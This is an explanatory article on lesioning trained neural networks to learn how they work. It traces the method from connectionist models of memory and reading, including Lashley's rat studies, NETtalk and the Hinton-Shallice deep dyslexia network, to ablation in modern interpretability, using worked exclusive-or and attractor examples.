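# Network pathology: learning how a neural network works by damaging it

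## What it means to damage a neural network

Network pathology is the practice of deliberately damaging a trained neural network and inferring from its mistakes what the damaged parts did when intact. A neural network is a computer program made of many simple elements that pass numbers to one another. Because it learns from examples, no programmer writes down the steps that lead from a question to an answer, and anyone who wants to know those steps has to work them out afterwards. Neurologists, who faced a similar problem, learned a good deal about the brain from patients with brain injuries. From the 1970s on, researchers who built networks as models of human memory, reading and speech, an approach called connectionism, tried the neurologists' method on their own models. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of modern systems such as language models, still use it, mostly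 under the name "ablation". The name "network pathology" goes back to a dispute in the early 1990s over what connectionist models explain.

*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) describes the standard procedure in connectionist research. Researchers train a network on a task, damage it, explore how its behaviour changes, and draw conclusions for a theory of the mind. Connectionists hoped to learn about people this way, whereas interpretability researchers want to explain the network itself.

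### Units, weights and training

A unit is one element of a network. Its state at any moment is a number, its activation, and it sends this number along connections to other units. Every connection has a weight, positive or negative, which multiplies the number passing along it. Thomas and McClelland, in *Connectionist models of cognition*, write the sum that arrives at a unit i, its net input, as

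netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

where aⱼ is the activation of a sending unit j and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from j to i. An activation function then turns the net input into the unit's own activation. In the simplest case this function is a threshold: the unit fires (activation 1) if its net input exceeds a set value, and otherwise stays at 0. Most connectionist models use a smoothed threshold, the sigmoid, because the usual training method needs a function with a slope.

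Units are usually arranged in layers. Input units represent the problem, output units represent the answer, and hidden units lie between them. In a feed-forward network, activity passes through the layers once, from input to output. A recurrent network also has connections that lead back, so activity circulates. Many recurrent networks settle into an attractor, a stable pattern of activity that nearby patterns move towards. Such a network can recover a stored pattern from a distorted copy.

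Training starts from random weights. The training program gives the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The standard procedure for networks with hidden units is backpropagation, which calculates each weight's effect on the error by working backwards layer by layer from the output.

This procedure doesn't give any unit a job that a person could look up later. The number of weights alone makes a network hard to interpret. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, connecting each of 100 input units to each of 100 output units takes 10,000 weights. But having fewer weights would not help much, because a weight of 0.3 means nothing alone. Its effect depends on what activates the sending unit, which depends on the weights before it, and on what the receiving unit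 affects.

Trained networks also tend to use distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. Plunkett contrasts this with localist schemes, where a single node stands for an entire concept. A distributed network has no "horse" unit for a reader to label, as a localist one would. Because each item is spread over many units, a network often keeps working after it loses some connections, and its performance falls gradually as it loses more. Connectionists call this graceful degradation.

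### A network small enough to damage by hand

Two hidden units are enough to compute exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this problem famous in 1969 by showing that a network without hidden units cannot solve it. The output of such a network fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. Because θ is not negative, their sum also exceeds θ, and the output wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

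Hidden units remove the difficulty:

- h1 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5, that is, if at least one input is on.
- h2 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5, that is, if both are on.
- The output fires if h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5.

Every weight is 1 except the one from h2 to the output, which is −1. On (1,1), both hidden units fire and their effects cancel, so the output stays off.

| Inputs (x1, x2) | Intact | h2 removed | h1 removed | All weights × 0.6 |
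|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | **1** | 0 | **1** |

Without h2, nothing inhibits the output on (1,1), so the network computes ordinary "or" and gets only that input wrong. Without h1, nothing raises the output above its threshold, so it stays off for every input.

Multiplying all the weights by 0.6, while leaving the units and thresholds unchanged, gives the same answers as removing h2. A single active input still delivers 0.6 to h1, enough to pass its threshold of 0.5, and h1 still delivers 0.6 to the output. But two active inputs now deliver only 1.2 to h2, which needs more than 1.5, so h2 never fires. Severing the connection from h2 to the output would also give the same answers, so the deficit alone doesn't show which kind of damage caused it.

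Damage can still distinguish networks that behave identically while intact. Exclusive-or has another solution, in which h1 fires if x1 − x2 exceeds 0.5, h2 fires if x2 − x1 exceeds 0.5, and the output fires if h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5. Here h1 fires only on (1,0) and h2 only on (0,1). The two intact designs give the same output on all four inputs. But removing h1 from the new design makes it fail only on (1,0), and removing h2 makes it fail only on (0,1). Removing a hidden unit from the original design never produces either result.

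### Five kinds of damage

A lesion is any deliberate damage to a trained network. Guest and colleagues sorted the lesions in the connectionist literature into five kinds, each with one number that sets its severity.

| Kind of damage | Formula | A possible outcome in the exclusive-or network |
|---|---|---|
| Severing connections | each weight w becomes m·w, where m is 0 with probability q and 1 otherwise | the connection from x1 to h1 goes; error on (1,0) only |
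| Removing units | the same, with a single m for all the outgoing weights of a unit | h2 goes; "or" |
| Noise on weights | w becomes w + ε, with ε from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance σ² | both weights into h2 fall to 0.7, and their sum of 1.4 misses the threshold; "or" |
| Noise on activations | a becomes a + ε, with ε as above | h1 sends 0.4 instead of 1 on (1,0), and the output stays off |
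| Scaling weights | every w becomes s·w, with s between 0 and 1 | s = 0.6; "or" |

Removing a unit has the same effect as cutting all of its outgoing connections. Adding noise to activations blurs a representation, while removing units deletes parts of it. Scaling dampens the whole network, and Guest and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to lowering the gain of the activation function, which is how strongly a unit responds to a given input. Connectionists argued for decades over whether the five kinds of damage do the same harm in practice.

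The scaling result depends on leaving the thresholds intact. In most trained networks, a unit's threshold is itself a weight, the bias weight, on a connection from a unit that is always active. Modellers normally exempt bias weights from damage. If the thresholds in the exclusive-or network were scaled by 0.6 along with everything else, both sides of each comparison would shrink by the same factor and no answer would change. The deficit therefore comes as much from the convention of exempting bias weights as from the damage.

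Work on language models has added other kinds of lesion. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares two. One sets a unit's output to zero, and the other replaces the unit's weights with random values, so that it stays active but loses what it learned. Ablation, the most common lesion in interpretability, removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to a substitute such as an average. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists these options along with noise and values from other inputs.

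Apart from scaling, every kind of damage in the table involves chance, and lesions of equal severity can have quite different effects. The exclusive-or network has six connections. Cutting either connection into h2, or the one out of it, makes the network compute "or". Cutting the connection from h1 to the output stops it from responding to any input. Cutting the connection from x1 to h1 stops it from responding to (1,0), and cutting the one from x2 to h1 stops it from responding to (0,1). A researcher who made only one cut could therefore report any of four deficits as the effect of losing a connection. Severing each connection with a probability of one in six doesn't guarantee one cut either. The draws are independent, so about a third of such lesions leave the network untouched.

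The effect of a lesion can depend on which weights it removes, so modellers lesion a network many times at each level of damage and take the mean. Over the six single cuts, the exclusive-or network gives 17 right answers out of 24, or 71%, but five of the cuts give 75% and one gives 50%, so the individual scores should be reported with the mean. In *Are imaging and lesioning convergent methods for assessing functional specialisation?*, Thomas, Purser and colleagues trained 12 copies of a larger network, each from different random starting weights, to form English past tenses. The network had two routes from input to output, one direct and one through 20 hidden units. They made 10 random lesions to each route of each copy, 240 in all, and each lesion removed half of the route's weights. Averaging over the 10 lesions let them attribute a result to the route as a whole rather than to the particular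 weights removed.

### Damage compared with retraining and with recording

Engineers often use "ablation study" for a different experiment. They leave a component out of a system's design, train the reduced system from scratch, and compare its score with the full system's to see whether the component is worth having. In network pathology, researchers damage a component of a network that has already been trained and leave the rest unchanged, to learn what the component does in that particular network.

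Damaging the exclusive-or network gives very different results with and without retraining. Without retraining, removing hidden unit h2 leaves a network that computes "or", while removing h1 silences its output. Retraining after either loss removes this difference, because both leave a network with one hidden unit, which can get at most three of the four inputs right whatever its weights. The result after retraining measures what a network of that size can do and no longer shows the separate roles of h1 and h2.

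Psychologists had been explaining children's developmental disorders by assuming that one component had failed to develop while the others grew normally. In *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002) named this assumption Residual Normality and used simulations to show that damaging the same model before or after training can have very different effects. In simple networks, the rest of the system compensates or changes as it learns around an early fault, so the final deficit is partly a product of learning.

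Some experiments mix the two methods. *Left/Right Brain, human motor control and the implications for robotics* (2024) describes lesions to a network with two halves modelled on the hemispheres of the brain. The outputs after a lesion were too poor to mean much, so the experimenters trained only the output layer for one more epoch (a single pass through the training examples) before testing. Any remaining deficit is therefore what retraining the output layer could not correct, which may be much smaller than the loss the lesion caused.

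Recording is the other method closely related to network pathology. The researcher leaves the network intact and notes which units are active during each task, much as brain imaging does with people. A unit's activity does not establish that the answer depends on it. In the exclusive-or network, for example, h1 is active on both (1,0) and (1,1), so a recording would link it equally to both. But removing h1 does no harm on (1,1), where the output should be off anyway.

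Thomas and colleagues lesioned their past-tense networks and also measured activity in the intact networks, and the two methods gave conflicting results. Accuracy on regular verbs fell from 100% to 55.8% after damage to the direct route and to 76.5% after damage to the indirect route. For highly irregular verbs such as go–went, the order was reversed, with accuracy of 47.3% after direct damage and 29.0% after indirect damage. The lesions therefore linked irregular verbs to the indirect route, but total activity wrongly linked them to the direct route. A closer look suggested that this happened because regular and irregular verbs produced different patterns of activity in the indirect route, which were present in the recordings but lost when activity was summed over the whole route.

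### From a deficit to a separate part

A deficit is the performance that a lesion costs, and its size is a subtraction. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines it class by class, where a class is one of the categories the network sorts its inputs into:

Δ(i) = accuracy of the intact network on class i − accuracy of the lesioned network on class i

Measuring performance separately for each class matters because an overall score can hide a loss limited to certain classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some single units in a small network were important for overall performance, while others mattered only for one class.

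A deficit suggests that the damaged part was necessary for the task, but Thomas and colleagues caution that in a brain, the injured region may do none of the computing and merely lie on the path between regions that do. The absence of a deficit doesn't show that a part is unused, because another part may do the same job. If the exclusive-or network had a second copy of h2, also with a weight of −1 to the output, removing either copy would change no answer, but removing both would again produce "or". Damage may also give the surviving units inputs unlike any they received in training. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a pattern of deficits as "a controlled stress test of model behavior" and does not infer a component's normal function directly from it.

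Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through brain injury, put more trust in comparisons between tasks. A single dissociation is a lesion that impairs one task much more than another. It may mean that the tasks rely on different parts, but it may also mean only that one task is harder, so any damage affects it first. For example, scaling the exclusive-or weights by 0.6 damages them all evenly, yet the network fails only on (1,1), because h2's input exceeds its threshold by a smaller proportion than the other units' inputs exceed theirs.

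A double dissociation is a pair of lesions, one of which mainly impairs task A and the other mainly task B. *Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) gives the classic example. Paul Broca's patients, who had damage towards the front of the left hemisphere, could understand speech but not produce it. Carl Wernicke's patients, whose damage was further back, could speak but understood little. A difference in difficulty between the two tasks cannot alone explain both results, because whichever task is harder, one group did better on it than on the easier one. For this reason, *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) ranks a double dissociation above a single one as evidence of separate functions, and *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes it as neuroscience's gold standard for establishing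 modularity. A module here is a part that does one job largely independently of the others.

The exclusive-or network can be used to test this inference because the right answer is known. The network can be treated as having two tasks, firing on (1,0) and (0,1) and staying off on (0,0) and (1,1). Removing h1 eliminates its accuracy at firing but doesn't affect its accuracy at staying off. Removing h2 doesn't affect its accuracy at firing but halves its accuracy at staying off. This is a clean double dissociation, and the network does contain two separate units, but it would be wrong to conclude that h1 handles firing and h2 handles staying off. h1 detects the presence of any input, including (1,1). h2 contributes nothing on (0,0) and serves only to cancel h1, so the two hardly work independently.

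Medler and colleagues had the same problem with a network trained on four kinds of logic problem. They removed its nine hidden units one at a time. Removing the fifth caused 192 errors, all on "if … then" problems, and removing the sixth caused another 192, all on "not both … and" problems. When they examined the intact network, the sixth unit did specialise in "not both … and" problems, but the fifth responded to both kinds, which they could not have learned from the errors alone.

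A more basic objection is that the separate parts may not exist. Chater argued that double dissociations can appear in a fully distributed system with no isolable subsystems. The exclusive-or network produces one even when no lesion targets a particular part. With every weight at 0.6 of its proper value, the network always fires when it should, but it also fires in half the cases where it should stay off. At 0.4, nothing reaches the output's threshold, so the network stays off whenever it should but fails to fire in every case where it should. The two lesions have opposite effects but differ only in severity. The result at 0.4 is partly an illusion, since an output that can never fire is bound to be right whenever the answer is 0. Thomas and colleagues raise the same worry about lesion data in general, arguing that results under increasing damage may reflect the system's resting activations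 rather than any specialisation.

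## The first lesioned networks, 1978 to 1987

The first researchers to lesion a network took their question from experiments on rats. In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley tried to find where in the brain an animal stores what it has learned. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, psychologists of the time pictured the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a switchboard in which learning each habit changed specific connections. If so, destroying the right spot should erase one habit and leave the others intact.

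Lashley made lesions of different sizes in different regions of rats' cortex and tested the rats in mazes of varying difficulty. In a 1929 monograph he reported that the size of a lesion mattered a great deal and its location did not. He drew two principles from this, both quoted in W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*. Equipotentiality is the apparent capacity of any intact part to carry out functions lost when other parts are destroyed. Mass action is the tendency of performance to fall in proportion to the total damage.

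Neither principle covered everything the brain does. Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, acknowledged that for some functions an animal either has the necessary area or can't perform at all. They also cautioned that the evidence that equal damage in different areas has equal effects came from few cases. Decades later Roger Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, sorted Lashley's data on the retention of habits by the size and place of each lesion. The deficits caused by damage to the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, depended relatively little on total lesion size. Thomas concluded that these data gave questionable support to both principles, and that Lashley had tested too few animals to settle the matter for new learning.

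Even perfect data would not have shown that memory is spread out. Suppose a system stores four habits in four separate places. Destroying any one place removes a quarter of the habits and destroying any two removes half, so the total score falls as the lesion grows, wherever the lesion is. An experimenter who recorded only the total would see mass action even though each habit is stored in its own place. A maze poses the same problem if a rat can find its way by sight, touch and smell, because damage to any of these senses could slow it down.

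### Wood's lesions of an associative memory

With a network, the experimenter knows beforehand how the memory is stored and can check what a lesion does to it. Charles Wood did this in 1978, in a paper he presented as variations on a theme by Lashley. He lesioned a model that James Anderson, Jack Silverstein and two colleagues had published the year before. The model stored associations between patterns of activity by adjusting each connection according to the activity at both its ends. All the associations shared the same weights, so no connection was dedicated to a single one. Anderson and Silverstein (1978), in *Reply to Grossberg*, called their approximations oversimplifications that let them discuss a few aspects of a very complex system.

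Wood found that damage to this one distributed system could produce both kinds of result, an even loss like Lashley's and effects that looked local. A memory with four input units and one output unit is enough to show how that can happen. It has to learn four patterns:

- A = (1, 1, 1, 1), answer +1
- B = (1, −1, 1, −1), answer +1
- C = (1, 1, −1, −1), answer +1
- D = (1, −1, −1, 1), answer −1

For each input unit, the learning rule multiplies the unit's activity by the right answer, adds up the four products and halves the sum:

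wⱼ = ½ Σ (answer × xⱼ)

The resulting weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The output is the sign of the output unit's net input. For pattern B, the net input is 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the output is positive, which is correct. Each unit pushes the output towards the right answer for three patterns and towards the wrong answer for the fourth. The table shows how strongly the net input favours the right answer after various lesions. At zero there is no answer, and below zero the answer is wrong.

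| Units removed | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column follows Lashley's principles exactly: the mean drops by 0.5 for each unit removed, whichever unit it is. But the columns for the individual patterns show a double dissociation. Removing units 1 and 2 abolishes the answers to A and C and spares those to B and D, while removing units 3 and 4 does the reverse. The dissociation arises because A and C happen to be alike on units 1 and 2 and different on units 3 and 4. The memory does not keep A and C in one half and B and D in the other, though a researcher who saw only the deficits might well conclude that it does.

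So whether a loss is even or selective does not show whether the store is localised or distributed. Tim Shallice, a neuropsychologist who later lesioned networks himself, was not persuaded that Wood's result threatened his field's methods. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993) reports his two objections. Wood had separated associations within one task, whereas neuropsychologists compare independent tasks, such as reading and speaking. The model was also so small that individual units and connections had a large influence on its behaviour, which is unlikely in a realistic network. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes a similar later consensus that the effects came largely from single neurons acting as modules.

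The four-unit memory shows why the objection about size is strong. If it had 1,000 copies of each input unit, the push towards each right answer would be 2,000. A lesion that removed half of the 4,000 units at random would leave a push of about 1,000 for every pattern, typically varying by only about 27 either way, so no pattern would fail. The dissociation would return only if a lesion removed the copies of units 1 and 2 and missed the others. That could still happen in a brain, where an injury destroys neighbouring tissue, if units with similar responses lay close together. But the brain would then have some local organisation, and the neuropsychologist would be partly right to infer it.

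### Twenty words and their meanings

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski looked at the content of the errors as well as their number. Their 1986 network learned the meanings of 20 three-letter words. Input units represented the letters, 30 output units represented features of meaning, and 20 intermediate units connected the two. Plaut and Shallice explain in *Deep Dyslexia* (1993) that the aim was to see how distributed representations can connect two arbitrarily related domains. Nothing in the spelling of "cat" and "cot" indicates that one is an animal and the other a bed, so the network could not rely on a general rule.

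The network was a Boltzmann machine, a recurrent network whose units switch on and off partly at random. A unit's net input sets only the probability that it is on:

p(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−net/T))

T is a "temperature" that sets the amount of randomness. Over time the network settles into a pattern that fits its weights well. During training, the program measures how often each pair of connected units is on together, both when it supplies the right answer and when the network runs freely. It raises the weight between two units if they are on together more often when the program supplies the answer, and lowers it if they are on together less often.

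The trained network made almost no errors. When Hinton and Sejnowski removed single intermediate units, 1.4% of its responses were wrong. This is evidence against the simple theory that each of the 20 units represented one of the 20 words, because removing a unit would then have made one word fail every time, an error rate of 5%. But many other designs would also have a low error rate, including one with spare copies of everything, so the result does little to show which of them the network used.

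In 59% of the errors, the output was the exact meaning of another word. Thirty features that can each be on or off allow about a billion combinations, and the network had learned only 20 of them as meanings. One would expect such errors from a network with attractors, because the missing unit shifts the starting point and the network then settles into the attractor for another word. If damage merely blurred the output, most errors would be near misses, such as the right meaning with a feature or two missing. If each word had its own unit, losing that unit would leave the word with no meaning at all.

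The substitutes also resembled the correct word in spelling, meaning or both more often than they would by chance. Plaut and Shallice saw some similarity to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain injury in which a patient may read "river" as "ocean". Hinton and Sejnowski had not set out to model patients, and Plaut and Shallice called the demonstration highly simplified. But the demonstration led to the larger reading model that Hinton built with Shallice a few years later.

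### Recovery of words that nobody retrained

Hinton and Sejnowski also retrained their network after damaging it, and it recovered much faster than it had originally learned. More surprisingly, it improved on words they had left out of the retraining. The words had no systematic relation to one another, so practice on some should not have taught the network anything about the rest.

The explanation is that damage had displaced the old knowledge without erasing it. A simplified case shows the effect in a few lines of algebra. Take one output unit that adds up its weighted inputs, and two input patterns, P and Q, each scaled to length 1. Their overlap c is the sum of the products of their elements; it is 0 for unrelated patterns and 1 for identical ones. The trained weights give the right output for both. Now add random noise to every weight, so that the average squared error on each pattern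 is σ². Retraining on P alone, by the smallest change that corrects it, removes the part of the noise that lies in the direction of P. Some of the error on Q came from that same part, so the average squared error on Q falls as well:

error on Q after retraining on P = σ²(1 − c²)

In a network that never learned Q, training on P raises the average error on Q. If all weights start at zero and the right answers for P and Q are +1 or −1, independently of each other, the squared error on Q is initially 1. After training on P, the network's output on Q is c or −c, with a sign that is as likely to be wrong as right, so the average squared error on Q rises to 1 + c². With an overlap of 0.5, training on P cuts the error on Q by a quarter in the damaged network and raises it by a quarter in the new one.

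Relearning can therefore test whether a network stores different words in the same weights. If a word improves without practice, some of what the network learned about it must be stored in weights that the practised words also use. If each word had its own connections, the overlap would be zero and the unpractised words would not recover. However, the algebra assumes small random shifts in the weights of a much simpler network. A lesion that deletes units permanently removes part of the old solution, and the surviving units may have to find a new one.

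### Noise in a network that reads aloud

A sceptic could still attribute any result from a 20-word network to its small scale. NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987, was far larger. They trained it by backpropagation to pronounce English text. Given seven letters at a time, it had to produce the speech sound for the middle one, using the others as context. Verschure notes in *Connectionist explanation* that many people took it as the paradigmatic example of the connectionist approach.

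Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged NETtalk by adding a random amount, positive or negative, to every weight, and then widened the range of these amounts. Small changes had little effect on its pronunciation, which degraded gracefully as the changes grew. Part of the reason is that random errors tend to cancel. Each of the seven letters in the window switches on one input unit, so a hidden unit receives seven active inputs at a time. If every weight shifts by up to 0.1 in either direction, the hidden unit's net input could shift by as much as 0.7, but it typically shifts by only about 0.15.

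They then retrained the damaged network and compared it with the original at the stage of its first training when it had performed equally badly. The damaged network improved faster from there. Because both started from the same accuracy, a higher starting score can't explain the difference. Two networks with the same score can therefore differ in how much they retain from earlier training, as the neglected words in the Boltzmann machine also showed.

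As Verschure points out, Hinton and others took this kind of robustness as a sign that connectionist models are biologically plausible, but it is weak evidence. Brains often keep working after losing some cells, but so does any system with enough spare parts, and Lashley's curves had already turned out to fit more than one kind of memory. Graceful degradation rules out designs in which each small part is indispensable, but it is compatible with many others.

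It also obscures what a particular part does. NETtalk's noise was added to every weight at once, so the resulting errors could not be traced to any one weight. Hinton and Sejnowski removed one unit at a time, but the error rate was only 1.4%. Testing all 400 combinations of 20 units and 20 words once would produce fewer than six errors, or about one for every three or four units removed. Repeating the tests would measure the effect of removing each unit more precisely, but the other 19 units would still mask most of what that unit contributed.

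## The damaged reading network, 1989 to 1993

Geoffrey Hinton built his next lesioned network with Tim Shallice, the neuropsychologist who had criticised Wood's model, to reproduce the mistakes of people with deep dyslexia. They published it as a technical report in 1989 and as a journal article in 1991. Guest and colleagues count the work among the earliest uses of a damaged network to explain patients' deficits.

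People with deep dyslexia replace words with others of similar meaning, and nearly all of them also make visual errors, saying a word that looks like the one on the page, such as "sandals" for "scandal". Some errors are mixed, such as "skirt" for "shirt", where the two words are similar in both spelling and meaning. People with deep dyslexia cannot pronounce invented words, so most researchers assume that they have lost the ability to turn letters directly into sounds and have to read by way of meaning.

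Theories of the time represented reading as a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. In such a diagram, damage near the letters explains visual errors and damage near the meanings explains semantic ones, so a patient who makes both must have two faults. That makes it hard to explain why nearly every patient makes both. One possible explanation is that the two components lie close together in the brain, so one injury usually damages both. Plaut and Shallice reply that this doesn't account for mixed errors, which are both visual and semantic, because at least two patients made more of them than two independent faults would produce. There are also three known patients who made semantic errors but few or no visual ones.

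A rival theory is that these patients read with the right hemisphere of the brain. Shillcock, in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Language*, cites similar reading in people who had had their left hemisphere surgically removed or disconnected. But Plaut and Shallice mention a patient with many features of deep dyslexia who lost the ability to read after a second stroke in the left hemisphere. Shillcock considers the theory compatible with a network model because it locates the reading without explaining how it goes wrong.

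### Forty words, two pathways

The network had to turn the spelling of a word into its meaning. Its vocabulary was 40 words of three or four letters, eight from each of five categories: indoor objects, animals, parts of the body, foods and outdoor objects. Each of 28 input units stood for one letter in one position. Each of 68 meaning units stood for a feature that Hinton and Shallice had chosen by hand, such as "has legs" or "found on farms". A typical word had about 15 of these features. Words in the same category tended to share many features, but a word's spelling gave no clue to its meaning.

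A direct pathway carried activity from the letter units through 40 intermediate units to the meaning units. A clean-up pathway ran from the meaning units to 60 further units and back, which allowed combinations of features to influence other features. In this small vocabulary, for example, neither "green" nor "found in woods" implies that a thing is alive, but the two together do. A clean-up unit that responds to the combination can switch on "living" if the direct pathway has failed to.

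Connecting all these layers fully would have taken 12,000 weights: 28 × 40 from letters to intermediate units, 40 × 68 from there to the meaning units, and 68 × 60 in each direction between the meaning and clean-up units. Hinton and Shallice included a random quarter of them. They also connected meaning units for closely related features, such as different colours, which brought the total to about 3,300.

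They trained the network by backpropagation through time, a version of backpropagation for recurrent networks. For each word, the program set the letter units to represent the spelling, set every other unit to 0.2, and ran the network for seven updates. It measured the error over the last three updates and traced it backwards through the earlier ones. The network therefore had to reach the right meaning within a few updates and stay there. After about 1,000 passes through the vocabulary, every meaning unit was within 0.1 of its correct value for every word.

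Hinton and Shallice then damaged the network by removing a random proportion of the units in one layer or the connections between two layers, or by adding noise to the weights. They made ten random lesions of each type at each level of severity and tested all 40 words after each lesion.

### When does a blurred meaning count as a word?

A damaged network rarely produces a meaning exactly, so the experimenters needed a rule for deciding which word, if any, it had read. They compared its output a with each word's correct pattern b by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

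cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The cosine is 1 if the two patterns have the same proportions and 0 if they have no active feature in common. The output counted as a response only if its cosine with one word exceeded 0.8 and was at least 0.05 higher than its cosine with any other word. Otherwise it counted as an omission.

For a word with 15 features, an output with ten of them fully on and no others has a cosine of √(10/15), or 0.82, and passes the first test, while an output with only nine has a cosine of 0.77 and fails. Wrong features do more harm than missing ones. An output with 12 correct features and three wrong ones has a cosine of 12/15, or 0.80, and just fails.

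This rule can only return one of the 40 words, so we learn little from the damaged network's errors being real words and more from which words they were. Hinton and Shallice called an error visual if the two words shared at least one letter, semantic if they belonged to the same category, and mixed if both were true. Misreading "cat" as "cot" was a visual error, as "dog" a semantic error, as "rat" a mixed error, and as "mug" an unrelated error. Among all pairs of different words, 36% shared a letter, 18% shared a category and 6.2% shared both. A network that made errors at random would therefore make about 30 purely visual, 12 purely semantic, 6 mixed and 52 unrelated errors out of every 100.

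### Every kind of error from nearly every site

Lesions almost everywhere produced visual, semantic and mixed errors at rates above chance, judged against the number of unrelated errors. The only exception was damage to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, which did the least harm. Damage near the letters raised the proportion of visual errors, and damage near the meanings raised the proportion of semantic ones. But even lesions confined to the clean-up pathway, which is not directly connected to the letters, caused more visual errors than chance.

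This is a serious problem for anyone who infers the site of an injury from the type of error. In this network, a fault in the processing of meaning could cause visual errors even when everything before it was intact, whereas a neuropsychologist who saw those errors would naturally suspect a fault in letter recognition. One lesion was also enough to produce all three types of error, so there was no need to assume that a patient who made all three had two lesions.

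The mixed errors need a separate check, because some would appear even if visual and semantic errors had nothing to do with each other. Suppose one fault produces visual errors without regard to meaning. By chance, a fraction s of its errors will also fall in the right category, and the experimenter will count them as mixed. Only the remaining 1 − s show up as purely visual. If V is the observed rate of purely visual errors, this fault must have produced V/(1 − s) errors in all, of which V·s/(1 − s) look mixed. The same reasoning applies to purely semantic errors, S, and the chance v that they share a letter. The expected rate of mixed errors, which Plaut and Shallice take from earlier work on patients, is

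M ≈ V·s/(1 − s) + S·v/(1 − v)

With s = 0.18 and v = 0.36, the formula is about 0.22V + 0.56S. Plaut and Shallice later rebuilt the network and damaged the connections from its letter units. Of the resulting errors, 30.3% were purely visual and 24.6% purely semantic. The formula therefore predicts that 20.5% (6.7 + 13.8) would be mixed, but 36.5% were. In Hinton and Shallice's original network, mixed errors exceeded the prediction for every type of lesion except damage to the connections from intermediate to meaning units. Evidently, the damaged networks were more likely to produce a word that resembled the right one both visually and semantically than they would have been if the two kinds of error were independent.

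When Hinton and Shallice removed every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network read 40% of words correctly and gave no response to the rest. In 91.7% of these omissions, its output was still closer to the average meaning of the correct category than to that of any other, compared with 20% expected by guessing. In 87.5%, it was closer to the correct word than to any other word in the category, compared with 12.5% by guessing. The damaged network had therefore usually kept the category and often most of the word, but the response rule stopped it from answering. When they instead removed 30% of the connections from the letters, the network read 35.3% of words correctly, and its output was closest to the correct category in only 48.3% of omissions.

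### How damage moves a boundary

The way the clean-up pathway works explains why damage to the processing of meaning can, surprisingly, cause visual errors. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, and a network tends to give similar outputs to similar inputs, but these two words need very different outputs. The direct pathway can produce two rough meanings that lie fairly close together, provided that each lies in the right basin of attraction, which is the set of starting patterns that lead to a given attractor. The clean-up pathway then moves each pattern to its exact meaning.

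One number, x, is enough to show how this fails. Let the meaning of "cat" be at −1 and that of "cot" at +1, and let x change at the rate

x − x³ + b

In the intact network, b is 0, so any negative x moves to −1 and any positive x moves to +1. The boundary between the basins is at 0. Suppose the direct pathway starts "cat" at −0.05 and "cot" at +0.05. The words start 0.1 apart and end up 2 apart, each at its correct meaning.

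Suppose damage to the clean-up pathway changes b to 0.1. The attractors hardly move, to −0.95 and 1.05, but the boundary shifts to −0.10. "Cat" still starts at −0.05, which is now on the "cot" side of the boundary, so x settles at 1.05. The network reads "cat" as "cot", although the letters and the direct pathway are undamaged. Damage to the direct pathway can produce the same mistake without moving the boundary, by starting "cat" at +0.03 instead of −0.05. The final pattern is an almost perfect "cot" in both cases, so we can't tell from the response which pathway was damaged.

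In the real network, x has 68 dimensions, and "cat" has neighbours on many sides. Its meaning is close to that of "dog", so a disturbance late in the process, when the pattern is already near the right region, may carry it into the basin for "dog". A disturbance among the letters is more likely to make the input resemble another word's spelling, which the rest of the network then processes as usual. "Rat" is close to "cat" in both meaning and spelling, which may be why mixed errors were so common.

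A single moving boundary can't explain why two words are sometimes swapped. With b at 0.1, "cat" becomes "cot" but "cot" remains "cot", whereas one patient read "thunder" as "storm" and "storm" as "thunder". Plaut and Shallice found a few such swaps in their own networks. After one lesion, "hip" became "lip" and "lip" became "hip". They suggest that the attractor for each word depends on different features of the starting pattern, so a lesion that removes both sets of features can send each word to the other's meaning.

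They also tested an older explanation, in which the brain keeps a list of known words and an injury deletes some of them. A patient who saw a deleted word would give the nearest one left. Any word given by mistake would therefore still be on the list, and the patient should be able to read it. But one of their damaged networks correctly read only 64.1% of the words it had given as errors. It gave no response to another 31.2%, though a strict response rule may account for many of these omissions, and it made further errors on 4.6%. The patient who confused "thunder" and "storm" could read only 54% of the words he had earlier given as semantic errors. A list can't explain these failures, because a word is either on it or deleted, but a network can give a word as an error and then fail to read it because an attractor can work for one starting pattern and fail for another.

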